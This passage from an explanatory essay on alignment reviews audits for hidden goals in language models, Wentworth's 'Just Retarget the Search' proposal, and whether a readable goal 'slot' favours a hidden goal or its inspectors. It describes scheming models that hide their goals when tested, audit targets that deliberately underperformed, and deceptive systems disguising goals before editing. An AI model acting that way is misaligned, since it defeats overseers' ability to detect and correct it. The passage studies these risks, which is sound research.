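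Other methods compare a model before and after the training that gave it the hidden behavior. Kocher and colleagues run both versions on ordinary web text and look for words that the later version consistently scores higher as possible next words. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in passages about something else. On models with hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases, without anyone having to guess them in advance. The method uses only these scores, so it can reveal that something changed but not where in the model.

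In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent identified the broad purpose of a model's extra training in 91% of cases when it could see how the model's internal activity had changed. But the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be just as hard to detect, and inspectors would have no earlier version of the model without the goal for comparison. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from auditing games can vary significantly with how researchers trained the target model, and that it is unclear whether those results apply to behaviors that arise naturally.

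The audits also don't show whether people could detect a competent schemer. In a game that Kocher and colleagues describe, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly; two of the five had deliberately done badly on certain tasks. Many of the behaviors that Sheshadri and colleagues instilled are habits, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. An auditing agent can find a habit by provoking it, but a schemer would avoid showing its final goal whenever it suspected a test.

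### Wentworth's proposal to overwrite the target

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes to change the goal as well as read it. He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search" and makes two assumptions. One is that the system develops a retargetable search process. The other is that natural abstraction gives the system an internal concept of something that would be safe to aim at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). The procedure then has three steps:

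1. Identify the system's concept of the chosen target.
2. Identify the search process.
3. Set the input of the search process to that concept.

In the greenhouse system, this could mean replacing "grow as many tomatoes as possible" with "do what the owner intends". Only the outermost call would get the new target, so the system could still choose its own subgoals. Wentworth thinks people would more likely have to write the target in the system's internal language than find the right concept there ready-made. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in that language than "human values".

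He claims that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system ends up with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. He also likes the idea's simplicity, which makes most of the ways it could fail easy to see. Many other schemes use one poorly understood AI system to keep another in check, and he thinks these tend to move the hard part of the problem without solving it. A commenter added that the method would also work if programmers built the search process themselves instead of relying on training to produce it.

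Wentworth admits that his method leaves open what the target should be. An error there could be disastrous in a superintelligent system, so he wouldn't want to rely on the method for one. He defends it on the grounds that it reduces two problems to one. This is a gain if both assumptions hold, because developers with a good target in mind would no longer have to worry about whether training had instilled it. But it also removes a safeguard, because the system would pursue a mistaken target as reliably as a good one.

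Rohin Shah objected that retargeting would get no partial benefit from weaker interpretability tools. In a debate between two AI systems before a human judge, even a crude tool could help one system show that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting needs tools good enough to find the search process and the concept it should target, and to connect them correctly. Evan R. Murphy answered that developers could use what they read to retrain the system, which would help if they could read the target but not safely change it. He also suggested checking that a new model trained to imitate a slower, safer procedure had not developed an unwanted search process. Neither use helps if the tools can't reliably find the search, so Shah's objection largely stands for tools as weak as those in the recent audits.

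Another commenter worried that a deceptive system would hide its goal before anyone could edit it. The usual answer is to run the tools continuously from the start of training, so that developers see the goal before the system can disguise it, though this would be expensive. Wentworth similarly proposes retargeting the search regularly during training, even while it is only partly formed.

Training would then continue after each edit, and the new target would be stable only if it earned as much reward as the alternatives. If the engineers sometimes reward flattery by mistake, gradient descent will keep pushing a target of "do what the user intends" towards flattery. The engineers could restore the target with frequent edits, but they would be working against their own training process.

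The meaning of a target can also shift as the system learns. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) gives the example of an 18th-century altruist who tries to decide whether to eat meat by asking whether animals have souls. The altruist cares about something real, but "soul" describes it poorly, and after learning more he could replace it with any of several better concepts. An AI system with the target "what the user intends" might behave well at first, then discover distinctions that its original concept did not cover, such as the one between what users want now and what they would want after reflection.

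*The Pointer Resolution Problem* proposes making the desired target part of the reward throughout training, so that the system refines its concept of the target as its knowledge grows. Developers would then need a good specification of the target. This may not add work, since they would probably need one to retarget the system anyway, but it brings back the question of what the target should be. Wentworth's own answer is that the system should be competent enough to carry its target over when its concepts change. However, a competent system could do this in more than one reasonable way.

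Overwriting one slot is enough only if no other part of the system contains a separate goal. Mini and colleagues inferred that their maze network also tracks cheese outside the channels they edited, and Leela's later layers can override the result of its look-ahead. A retargeted system might likewise keep acting on old habits. It might also lose some of the shortcuts that made it good at its old goal, as in Xu's Stockfish example. Wentworth points out that if his assumptions are false, many rival schemes may fail too, and that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second point is doubtful if acquisitive behavior can arise without search, and he later agreed that it can.

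### A slot helps both sides

A hidden goal would be easier for a model to keep if it were stored in a separate slot. The model could improve at every task in training without the goal getting in the way, and it could look exactly like an honest model until it had an opportunity to act on the goal. But anyone who found the slot could read the goal and replace it while keeping most of the model's abilities. A goal spread across many habits would be harder to hide because it might show in small ways, as Bob's compassion does when he handles the animals, and training on other tasks would tend to alter it. It would also be harder to remove, because nobody could read it in one place or get rid of it with a single edit.

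Gradient descent computes how every parameter affects the reward, so it can change a goal without locating it. Inspectors need tools that find the slot and decode it, and the audits suggest that such tools are still unreliable. If a slot emerged in a capable system today, it would therefore probably help a hidden goal more than it would help the people looking for it, though better tools could reverse this.

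Without a slot, developers would have to rely more on further training and on testing behavior in many situations. Both should work better against a messy goal, which keeps influencing behavior, than against a clean one that stays inactive until it matters. Developers could also deliberately build a system with a readable slot, so they wouldn't have to search for it. They would still have to check that training hadn't given the system another goal elsewhere.
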